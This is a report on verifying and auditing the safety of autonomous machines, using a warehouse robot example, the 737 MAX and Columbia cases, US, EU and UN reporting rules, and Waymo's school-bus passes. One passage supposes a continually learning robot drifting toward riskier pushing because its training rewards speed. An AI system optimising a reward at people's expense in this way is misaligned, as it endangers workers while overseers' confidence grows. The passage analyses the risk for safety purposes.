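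Engineers can make more progress by separately estimating how often a triggering condition arises and how often the system then behaves hazardously. Betschinske and colleagues describe this method, which is now in an annex to ISO 21448. Suppose film of several hundred pushes shows, with 97.5% confidence, that somebody is behind the pallet in at most 2% of pushes. Engineers then run 370 trials with a dummy behind the pallet, and the robot stops every time. This shows, again with 97.5% confidence, that it fails to stop in at most 1% of such cases. Multiplying the bounds gives a harm rate of at most 0.02% per push, with at least 95% confidence overall. At 40 pushes a month, that is no more than about one harmful outcome in ten years. However, the trials provide little evidence about people if the robot detects them less reliably than the dummy.

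### When harmless events don't count

The formula for the bound assumes that every push is an independent test of the same risk. If 300 pushes all involve one empty pallet in one closed aisle, they may show that this arrangement is safe, but they are weak evidence about what happens beside a walkway. Pushes can also come in groups. If six robots push the same pallet within ten minutes and nobody is near it, the operator learns little more than it would from one push.

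A software update can change p. Suppose the robots make 300 harmless pushes before an update and 12 more after it. If the update could have affected how they approach pallets, only the 12 later pushes count, and the bound rises from 1% to 22%. Engineers can count the earlier pushes only if they show that the update did not affect the relevant behaviour, for example by repeating the earlier trials with both versions.

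Systems that keep learning are even harder to assess, because p may change a little every day without any release for engineers to test. If training rewards fast deliveries, a robot might gradually push harder or leave less room. The operator would then become more confident as the record grew, even though the robots were becoming more dangerous. The operator can freeze the learned behaviour between assessments or use only recent events, although using fewer events makes n smaller and the bound higher.

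Before starting a test, an operator must also decide when it will end. If a push injures someone on the 250th of 300 planned trials, the test has failed. Betschinske and colleagues explain that extending the test would raise the chance of accepting an unsafe system above the chosen 5%, so the engineers must change the system and begin a new test.

Some outcomes are harmless only by luck. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) give the example of a car that misses a pedestrian only because its route planner happened to choose a different path. Similarly, if a robot presses a pallet towards someone's leg and its wheels slip on a wet patch, the log will show a push without an injury. The operator should count this as a near miss, using a criterion set in advance, such as any push with a person within a metre of the pallet. Near misses are more common than injuries, so tracking them reveals a problem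 sooner.

### Four standards of acceptable risk

However precise the estimate of a risk, developers need a limit to judge whether it is acceptable. ISO 21448 lets them choose among several principles for setting that limit, and the same risk can be acceptable under one principle but not another.

Comparing a system with its predecessor is often easiest because the operator already has the data. GAMAB, a French principle in the standard, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable existing ones. This prevents a company from giving up safety for speed with each release, but it also allows old faults to remain. In the warehouse trials, the earliest software release pushed the pallet about as often as the current one does, so the current release would pass this comparison even though both push pallets that staff rely on.

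A competent human is a natural standard for a machine that replaces one. If robots injure fewer people than forklift drivers did, going back to drivers would cause more injuries. Waymo compares its robotaxis with human drivers in this way. It is harder to decide which humans to compare against and what to measure. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448 in which an automatic emergency brake must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If drivers in some country travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 such collisions, the limit is one needless braking per 3 million kilometres. This limit is strict in that most needless braking causes no collision, but lenient in that it assumes the brake would prevent all of the human drivers' rear-end collisions, which it cannot do.

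A comparison of averages may also fail to persuade the public. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) hypothesises, without offering data, that people judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If this is right, a forklift driver who thinks they would have looked behind the pallet will blame a robot for failing to, however low the fleet's injury rate is.

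An absolute limit, such as one serious injury per million robot-hours, doesn't become looser because a predecessor or a human was dangerous. It also lets the public compare different technologies by one measure. But somebody has to justify the number, and low limits are very hard to verify. A fleet of 100 robots that each work 20 hours a day would need about four years without a serious injury to show with 95% confidence that it meets that limit, assuming that nobody changed the robots during that time.

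The law has an advantage over all three because a company cannot choose it to suit its own results. The operator must keep fire exits clear even if its engineers calculate that a fire is unlikely. But legal compliance is a low standard for behaviour lawmakers have never considered, and there may be no rule about robots that nudge pallets. Koopman considers the usual automotive definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, a similarly low standard because it amounts to "not dangerous enough to be recalled".

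The standards are most useful together. The operator can treat the law and an absolute limit as minimum requirements, and use the comparisons to check whether it could reasonably do better.

### Whether a good average excuses a fault that can be fixed

Suppose forklifts injured six people a year in the warehouse and the robots injure two, one of them by pushing. If the sensitive bumper prevents the pushing injury and creates no new hazard, the operator is choosing between two injuries a year and one. The manager might argue that the pushing is acceptable because the robots are already three times as safe as the forklifts, but that comparison is irrelevant to whether to use the bumper.

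The ALARP principle in ISO 21448 fits this case. Under it, a company reduces risk as far as it reasonably can, taking cost into account. A repair that halves the warehouse's output to prevent one bruise in a century would not be reasonable. A repair would also be unreasonable if it added more risk than it removed, which could happen here if needless stops led staff to walk among the robots more often.

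The average matters more while the operator waits for a repair. If the bumper takes three months to arrive, the operator should expect 1.5 injuries in that time if forklifts replace the robots, but 0.5 if the robots keep running. Fencing off the worst aisle while the robots run would be safer still. A good average can therefore justify operating with a known fault for a limited time, but not leaving the fault unrepaired. The case for waiting also depends on how accurately the operator has estimated the risk in the meantime.

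### The risk estimate after the first 737 MAX crash

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, faced this decision in 2018. On 29 October a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A single faulty sensor had indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down.

The aircraft had developed the same problem on its previous flight, but that crew had switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior warning could cope (FAA, 2022). One success was weak evidence for that conclusion, because it left an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate (at 95% confidence), and the next crew to face the problem had already crashed.

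On 7 November the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised emergency procedure. It then estimated the remaining risk with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) gives the formula:

fleet risk = expected occurrences × probability of an unsafe outcome per occurrence × severity.

For the lifetime estimate, severity is the share of exposed people who would die, so the result is roughly a number of fatal accidents. Under the FAA's guideline for passenger fleets, a total above 0.02 over the fleet's remaining life may call for corrective action.

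The FAA completed its estimate on 3 December. It assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. For an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, it predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths in 30 years if nobody corrected MCAS, even with the revised procedure. These figures come from the final report on the aircraft by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which obtained the FAA document. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives 15.4 accidents over a lifetime of about 45 years. The two accounts agree on the fleet size and the approximate number of crashes, so the difference in lifetime affects only the yearly rate.

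The prediction was about 750 times the guideline, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and relied on the revised procedure until then. An FAA representative later told the Washington Examiner that it was clear from the beginning that an unsafe condition existed, and that such analyses often overstate the danger. Boeing said that its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that the timetable for the fix was consistent with both analyses (FlightGlobal, 2019).

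This defence has some merit. Nobody planned to fly the aircraft for 30 years without a fix, so the relevant risk was over the next seven months, with a much smaller fleet. If the predicted accidents are spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, a fleet of about 400 would have had a 2% to 3% chance of a fatal crash before July. This is a rough calculation, not the FAA's, but it shows how an alarming lifetime total can correspond to a short-term risk that officials might accept. The guideline doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers whether to require a correction. The National Academies found that TARAM sets no threshold for grounding an aircraft, and thought it shouldn't.

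The defence is weakest in its assumption about how often crews would fail, because the whole estimate is proportional to that rate. If one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, the lifetime prediction would be over 150 crashes, and the chance of a crash before July would exceed 20%. The FAA had good reason to expect the revised procedure to help, but it had only one recovery and one crash to judge how much. The House committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

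A range for the failure rate would have shown this weakness. But the National Academies found that TARAM's guidance compared only a single best estimate with the limits, without considering how uncertain that estimate was.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA did not ground the model immediately. Officials said they wanted more detailed data, according to a government review quoted in AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. While they waited, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of fatalities at 13 times the agency's standard, according to KTVZ. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March, after new data suggested a link between this crash and an earlier one.

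Before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA required that it be able to fly safely after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system without relying on the crew to carry out an emergency procedure quickly. Boeing also made MCAS compare two sensors and limited how far it could move the stabiliser. These changes reduced the risk without anyone needing to know what share of crews would react in time. The warehouse operator could likewise keep people out of the aisle instead of estimating how quickly they would jump clear.

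### What a benign verdict must state

Suppose the operator decides to allow pushing in aisle 7, which it has closed to people and gated at both ends. Writing only "benign" in the file would be dangerous, because somebody might later apply that verdict to another aisle or a new robot. The operator should include at least four things in the verdict.

| Part of the verdict | Entry for the warehouse |
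|---|---|
| Conditions | Empty pallets in aisle 7, with both gates locked, nobody inside, and the current software, bumper setting and floor surface |
| Evidence | 300 pushes on film, none of which pressed a pallet against a gate, so at most 1% would do so with 95% confidence; trials of the gate locks; the limit on risk and the reason for choosing it |
| Expiry | Three months from the date of the decision, or any change to the conditions, whichever comes first |
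| What would reopen it | A person in the aisle while robots are working; a push anywhere else; a loaded pallet that moves; a pallet against a gate; more than 60 pushes in a month |

The conditions should be specific enough for staff or software to check, such as "the gate is locked" rather than "low traffic". The evidence should include what the engineers counted as harm, since a system with no recorded injuries may still have damaged a gate. It should also include any result that counts against the verdict and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

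The verdict should expire sooner when the evidence is less certain. At 40 pushes a month, a bound of 1% allows up to 1.2 pallets against a gate in three months. Over two years, it would allow nearly ten, based on trials that nobody had repeated. At a three-month review, the operator will also have about 120 more pushes to examine, which could support a lower bound if the conditions have stayed the same.

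Each event that would reopen the verdict should have an SPI, so that the operator does not have to rely on someone noticing it in the footage by chance again. The limit of 60 pushes a month exists because the total risk rises with the number of pushes, even if each remains as safe as before. Somebody must also have the authority to act when an SPI crosses its threshold. If the verdict expires before anyone has reviewed it, the robots should go back to stopping for pallets until someone reviews it.

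## How auditors and regulators check the verdict

The operator's verdict on aisle 7 includes its conditions, evidence and expiry date. But the people who wrote it want the robots to keep working, and they have spent months working with one explanation of the pushing. An auditor, who might be a colleague from another site or an outside assessor, should be able to test the verdict against the evidence without relying on the operator's summary. Regulators have more power than auditors, but they often learn of a behaviour only if a rule requires someone to report it.

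### What an auditor should ask for

A short, well-written report can leave out what would change a reader's mind, so the auditor should ask for the underlying material.

| Request | What to check in the warehouse | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Original logs | Whether the raw bumper forces and footage match the count of 12 pushes in 60 passes | The operator supplies only charts, or the logs have gaps around the pushes |
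| Rejected explanations | The trials that eliminated a worn bumper and a software change | Nobody wrote down a prediction before the trials |
| Dissenting opinions | Who disagreed, in their own words, and who answered them | The file contains no disagreement at all |
| Basis for "benign" | What the engineers counted as harm, and the limit they compared the risk with | The only evidence is that nobody has been hurt |
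| Proof of the repair | Trials with and without the repair, in conditions where robots often push | The engineers tested the repair only where robots seldom push |

Operators most often get the last item wrong. A robot with a late order pushed the pallet in 30 of 40 trials, but in none with the sensitive bumper setting. The auditor should ask the engineers to restore the old setting and show that the pushing returns. If it doesn't, something else changed between the two sets of trials, and the bumper may not be what stopped the pushing.

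The auditor should also choose which cases to examine. If the operator has wrongly labelled 10% of its cases "benign", a random sample of 20 will miss all the errors about 12% of the time. A random sample of 29 brings that chance below 5%. These probabilities don't apply if the operator picks the sample, however large it is.

Missing information can be as serious as wrong information. Bouke examined 22 incidents with software agents, and the reports on five of them did not cover stopping behaviour. A reader of those reports can't tell whether the agent tried to stop and failed or kept going without trying to stop.

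### Sorting old cases again

The auditor can test the operator's labels by having other people label old cases again. For example, the auditor could give two reviewers the same 100 case files, with the verdicts, names and any record of later events deleted, and have each reviewer separately mark every case "benign" or "needs action".

| | Reviewer B: benign | Reviewer B: needs action |
|---|---|---|
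| **Reviewer A: benign** | 82 | 8 |
| **Reviewer A: needs action** | 4 | 6 |

The reviewers agree on 88 cases, which sounds impressive. But both of them call most cases benign, so they would often agree even if they were guessing. Reviewer A chose "benign" 90% of the time and reviewer B 86%, so the agreement expected by chance is

0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.14 = 0.788.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the reviewers achieved:

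κ = (0.88 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) = 0.43.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was modest because the reviewers agreed on only six of the 18 cases that at least one of them thought needed action.

With 100 cases, the 95% range for kappa is roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so the auditor shouldn't rely much on the exact figure. The individual cases are more useful. If the operator labelled five of those six cases "benign", the auditor should reopen those five first. The 12 disagreements probably show where the sorting rules are unclear.

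The same exercise can show whether the operator's standard has slipped. The auditor includes some cases from two years ago and some from last month. If the reviewers mostly agree with the old labels but find the recent ones too lenient, the operator has started to accept behaviour it once would have investigated.

Two reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Engineers from the same warehouse may both assume that a slow push from a machine is harmless, so at least one reviewer should come from outside that warehouse.

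### How NASA came to accept foam strikes

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, during launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA had come to accept such strikes over 22 years.

NASA's original requirements allowed almost no debris from the tank. The shuttle's heat-protection tiles and panels therefore had to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a one-gram paper clip dropped from 80 centimetres. After debris hit the shuttle on its first flight, in 1981, engineers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Foam kept falling on later flights, but the shuttles still landed, and staff began to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights.

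The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. NASA normally classed such a loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which meant that before the next launch someone had to solve the problem or prove it was not a threat.

| Launch | Foam lost from the left ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A piece measuring 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without correcting the foam |
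| January 1990 | Part of a large hole that extended into the ramp | Made small vent holes in nearby foam, on an unproven theory about trapped gas |
| June 1992 | A piece measuring 26 by 10 inches | One office called the damage an accepted risk; another said foam loss was not a safety issue |
| October 1992 and March 1994 | Two smaller pieces | None, because nobody noticed until the Board ordered a search of old images |
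| October 2002 | A piece measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which hit a booster rocket | Declined to class it as an anomaly and asked for an explanation after the next launch |

By 1993 NASA was closing other foam anomalies on the grounds that they were "in-family". NASA defined an in-family problem as one it had previously experienced, analysed and understood. Engineers had seen many foam strikes but did not understand why the foam came off or how much damage it could do. The Board blamed the continuing uncertainty on a lack of thorough hazard analysis. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for this acceptance of events that are not supposed to happen.

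Even a repair could make the deviation seem normal. A flight in 1997 returned with 109 marks more than an inch across. NASA classed the damage as "out-of-family", changed the foam and tested the new foam over nine flights. It then closed the anomaly because foam shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which according to the Board was only the level of earlier flights.

### The evidence for the next launch

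On 31 October 2002, managers reviewed whether the shuttle could fly again after the latest loss of foam from the ramp. According to one slide, foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three with known losses from a bipod ramp. If all 112 flights were independent tests of the danger, the 95% upper bound on the chance of dangerous damage would be 2.6%. But a flight on which no large piece came off provides little evidence about what a large piece can do. With only the three harmless losses, the upper bound is 63%, and with the six that the Board eventually counted before Columbia's last flight, it is still 39%.

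The same presentation included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. It also included the fact that experienced staff had applied the foam, but the Board thought their experience did nothing to reduce the chance of another loss.

NASA's safety office separately estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would not shed foam from the same area. It used a period of 61 flights that excluded three earlier known losses, and it treated the left and right ramps alike, although nobody had ever seen the right one shed foam. The office probably got its figure by counting one loss among 122 ramps, which gives just over 99%. The Board found that the left ramp had shed foam on seven of the 72 flights with usable images, or about one in ten.

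The managers accepted the case for flying. They first set a deadline of 5 December for explaining the October loss, although the next launch was due on 10 November, and then let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight as well.

An auditor could have found several problems that autumn without expertise in foam. Two offices had given the same damage incompatible labels. NASA had closed an anomaly by repairing the damage without fixing its cause, and had scheduled launches before explanations were due. Anyone with the design records could have checked the claim that the ramp was unchanged. The Board also found that NASA had no process for updating a hazard analysis when an anomaly occurred.

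NASA was also under visible pressure to launch. It needed ten flights in less than 16 months to finish a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and its headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. In a later chapter of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that NASA relied on past success instead of testing, and that barriers stifled professional disagreement.

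Auditors can also check how an operator handles concerns. According to *Self evaluation tool*, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers based on the Columbia space shuttle accident, people raised serious concerns within a day of launch, and nobody acted on them in the two weeks before the shuttle's return. An auditor can pick one concern from the operator's files and trace it from the person who raised it to the person who decided. If it never reached that person, the auditor should find out whether the same happened to others.

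### When every oddity becomes an investigation

Investigating every anomaly can also fail. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and many of its parts had anomalies on every mission. Because anomalies were normal, neither the foam that damaged Columbia nor the damaged seals that destroyed Challenger in 1986 stood out as a warning. A longer list of anomalies would not have helped unless somebody had ranked them.

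The warehouse recorded 200 surprises in 500,000 robot-hours, or about eight months of work for its 100 robots. Investigating every surprise for 30 hours would occupy about five people full-time. Investigating each of the 60 kinds once, and spending ten minutes checking that each repeat really is a repeat, would occupy fewer than two. The foam strikes became familiar because people said "we have seen this before", so the ten-minute check should confirm that the cause, the size of the effect and the people exposed are all the same.

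Staff may also stop reporting if each report requires an hour of paperwork. The fall in reports then looks like an improvement in the robots. An auditor can check by taking 20 events from each month's camera footage and counting how many staff reported. If they reported 12 in January and 5 in June, the fall is due more to staff reporting less than to the robots improving.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, faced the same choice when deciding which crashes companies must report. When it narrowed its requirements in 2025, it cut the estimated annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* says that duplicate reports had little value and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA kept the kinds of report that had most informed its past investigations. This is a sensible way to find more problems like those it has already investigated, but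 it gives little weight to reports that might reveal a new kind of problem.

### Whether hindsight makes the signs look obvious

Readers of the Columbia report know which anomaly killed the crew, but the managers in 2002 had to consider it among many others without that knowledge. Vaughan writes that continuing to launch made sense to managers and engineers under the circumstances as they made each decision. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried not to judge the foam decisions only in hindsight.

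Investigators can also see patterns that aren't there. Five of the seven known losses from the ramp happened on Columbia's flights, and the Board at first considered faulting NASA for missing this. It then realised that Columbia had carried a suitable camera earlier than most other shuttles, which made its losses more likely to be seen, and it attributed the pattern to that bias. The camera may not fully explain the pattern, because Columbia made just over a third of the flights with usable images, and chance alone would give it five or more of the seven losses only about 6% of the time.

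A more serious difficulty is that most case studies are about disasters. Suppose 90% of organisations that later have a major accident leave anomalies unexplained for months, but so do 60% of those that never have one. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so leaving anomalies unexplained would be weak evidence that an accident is coming. Nobody seems to know the real percentages, because few people investigate programmes in which nothing went wrong.

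This objection limits what an auditor can predict from such signs, but it doesn't excuse them. The claim that the ramp had not changed was false when it was made, and would have been false even if Columbia had landed safely. The general warning also predates the Columbia accident. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, had objected to treating earlier flights with eroded seals as evidence of safety, because the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

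Auditors should judge a decision by the evidence available at the time. Blind re-sorting helps because reviewers who don't know the outcome can't be influenced by it.

### What companies must report

An audit depends on the operator's cooperation, but a law can require a report and let somebody overrule the operator. Four sets of rules are particularly relevant to autonomous machines.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What a company must report | Who can overrule it |
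|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Current version in force since June 2025; runs until April 2028 | Certain crashes on public roads with automated driving in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds | NHTSA, using separate powers over defects |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Adopted in 2024; lawmakers have moved to delay the rules for high-risk systems | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities |
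| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted in 2023; applies from 20 January 2027 | Machines that present a risk and that the manufacturer has reason to think do not comply | National market surveillance authorities |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted on 24 June 2026 | "Critical and significant occurrences" | The national authority that approves the vehicle, in countries that use such approvals |

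Each of these rules would treat a new behaviour that has hurt nobody differently.

### The US order and the defect process

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. The order would not apply inside a warehouse, but it would apply to a robotaxi that started pushing wheeled bins out of its way. If the robotaxi moved a bin without damaging it, the company would have no crash to report. If it cracked the lid, the company would have to report the crash by the 15th of the following month, even if the damage was trivial, because the robotaxi struck an object. If it hit a pedestrian, the company would have to report the crash within five days of learning of it.

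Under the order, even an unverified customer complaint or news story counts as notice of a crash. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. But the order covers only crashes, so a company need not report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without touching anything.

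Several people asked NHTSA this year to change its reporting requirements. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA left its reporting order unchanged. It said that requiring reports of near misses would increase the burden on industry, and that it also uses consumer complaints and media reports to decide what to investigate. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give people another chance to ask for near-miss reporting.

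Even the crashes that companies report can't show how often a system fails. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles have driven. A company may have more reports only because its vehicles drove more miles.

The defect process can catch behaviour that the order misses. Under US law, a manufacturer must tell NHTSA about a safety-related defect whether or not anyone has crashed. Waymo's freeway recalls reached the agency this way, although the company reported no collisions. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a behaviour is a defect, so a company that has sincerely but wrongly labelled it "benign" will not report it.

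NHTSA can open its own investigation if it disagrees with the verdict, and can ultimately order a recall. It doesn't need to show that a part has broken. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. It planned to examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time, and how Waymo intended its cars to behave there (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

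The agency has also acted without waiting for a crash. When Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, on 3 September, NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency would examine the process and data behind Tesla's claim that the car met federal standards. Like the audit described above, the inquiry tests the basis for a company's conclusion. However, the standards cover a vehicle's equipment and performance, so the inquiry might not reveal odd driving behaviour.

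A pattern of behaviour can attract the regulator's attention even if few people have been hurt. In July NHTSA's head told companies to deal with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The agency wanted solutions by the end of the month, according to *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026). By then San Francisco's fire crews had been complaining about robotaxis for years, so the regulator is unlikely to respond the same way to the first few instances of a behaviour.

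### The two European laws

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, whether a provider must report an incident depends on the harm it causes. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, ten if somebody has died and two if critical infrastructure has been disrupted. Robots pushing pallets without hurting anyone would not meet the definition, and neither would a pallet blocking a fire exit until somebody moved it.

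Other parts of the Act could still apply. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and inform the authorities if they find that a system presents a risk. As with US defects, the provider has to recognise the risk first.

Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the cause. An operator would do well to follow the same rule for incidents that fall short of the legal definition.

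It is less clear when Article 73 applies and which systems it covers. Most of the Act's rules were set to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until as late as December 2027 for some and August 2028 for AI built into products. As adopted, the Act counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs an outside assessment. Lawmakers have also debated how the Act should treat machinery, so a warehouse operator should check the current consolidated text. Cars largely fall outside Article 73 because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle laws.

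The Machinery Regulation applies mainly before a machine is sold. Manufacturers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must consider the hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. An outside body must assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning.

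The limit on tasks makes this regulation more likely than Article 73 to catch harmless new behaviour. A learning robot meant to carry goods that has started to move pallets may be acting beyond its defined task, even if it has never touched a person. The manufacturer would then have to correct the robot, and inform the authorities if it presented a risk.

The regulation's use of "self-evolving" leaves two large gaps. The term doesn't cover the pushing in the invented warehouse, which came from two fixed settings. The regulation also doesn't define the term, so it is open to argument whether it covers a neural network that learned its behaviour in the factory and has not changed since.

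### The UN rules on automated driving

The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles in June (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. They must also have audited safety management systems that cover a driving system's whole life (UN News, 2026).

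According to a session record published by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This helps with new behaviour, because nobody can write a test for something they haven't imagined. If a robotaxi's safety case assumes that the car never moves objects, pushing even one bin contradicts that assumption, and the company's monitoring should detect it.

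It is less certain that the authorities would hear about it. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* says that manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", so somebody would have to decide that a pushed bin was significant. In May, a month before the forum adopted the rules, a list of further work recorded by GlobalAutoRegs still included how to implement monitoring in practice.

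Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless vehicles and tests to measure them. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. According to an entry on the Office of Management and Budget's website, the tests should be objective and repeatable, and NHTSA will also identify metrics to track safety outcomes.

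Objective tests give a company less room to argue than a safety case it wrote itself. They would probably work well for stopped school buses and closed lanes, now that these problems are well known. For a behaviour nobody has seen before, the UN approach is more promising, provided regulators read the monitoring data and challenge the manufacturer's interpretation.

### Safety boards, assessors and public investigators

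The people who check a verdict differ in what they can see, how freely they can disagree and how quickly they can act.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety board | Usually complete, including conversations that nobody wrote down | Weak; its members share the company's deadlines | Hours or days |
| Paid assessor | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate; the company can hire somebody else next time | Weeks or months |
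| Public investigator | Strong legal powers, but only after learning of the problem | Strong | Days to begin, months or years to finish |

An internal board is the only one of the three that can routinely act on the first day. Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving the day after the company's cars entered closed lanes near San Francisco. But an internal board can share the assumptions of the people it checks. NASA's safety office should have questioned the case for flying, but instead it supplied the 99% estimate. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* notes that the accident investigation board concluded NASA had no independent safety programme.

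Paid assessors have experience from other companies, so they may notice that a problem described as isolated is common elsewhere. Their independence depends heavily on the contract, which should let them choose their own cases, speak to staff in private and report disagreements to someone above the manager who hired them. A fixed term also helps, because assessors who can't lose the work halfway through have less to fear from an unwelcome finding.

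Public investigators can find things an organisation has overlooked for years. NASA discovered the two missed foam losses only after the Columbia Board told it to search its images. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how Uber's software classified the pedestrian in Tempe, but its final report came about 20 months after she died. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it relies on regulators and companies to carry them out.

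Regulators with the power to order changes can be faster, though not fast enough to protect people in the first weeks. NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi developer Avride on 6 May 2026 after finding 16 crashes, including some in which Avride's cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the agency received the company's recall of 223 vehicles on 20 August, three and a half months later. Until then, the people around those cars depended on Avride's precautions and on the safety monitor in the driver's seat.

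The warehouse operator could use these differences to decide who may open or close aisle 7. Any supervisor, board member or assessor should be able to close it to robots immediately, because closing it unnecessarily would only mean some lost work. Reopening it should require the agreement of someone who is not responsible for the warehouse's delivery times.

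## A worked case: robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin, and others did so in Atlanta. Waymo reported no collisions, but it had to explain the behaviour to NHTSA and to a school district whose bus cameras had recorded it. Their letters and filings record the decisions almost week by week.

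### Two reports from the same day

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo's field monitoring detected the event. Waymo later described it as the first known case of the behaviour when it filled in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The federal inquiry began after WXIA-TV in Atlanta broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) dates an Atlanta event of this kind to 22 September. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped, then steered around the bus's front corner, crossed in front of it and drove off down its left side while children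 were getting off on the right. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October with only this incident on file. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had probably been others.

The two documents may describe the same event, although this is not stated in either. If they describe separate events, different cars made much the same mistake on the same day, and the behaviour was probably already common.

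Every bus in Austin's school district carries cameras, and police issue a $300 citation after confirming a violation on the video, according to School Transportation News. By 20 November the district had counted 19 violations by Waymos. A district without cameras might have counted none, so Austin's figures are a poor guide to how often Waymos passed stopped school buses elsewhere.

### How a courtesy feature led cars past the buses

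Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to the company, this feature began causing the behaviour with a software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

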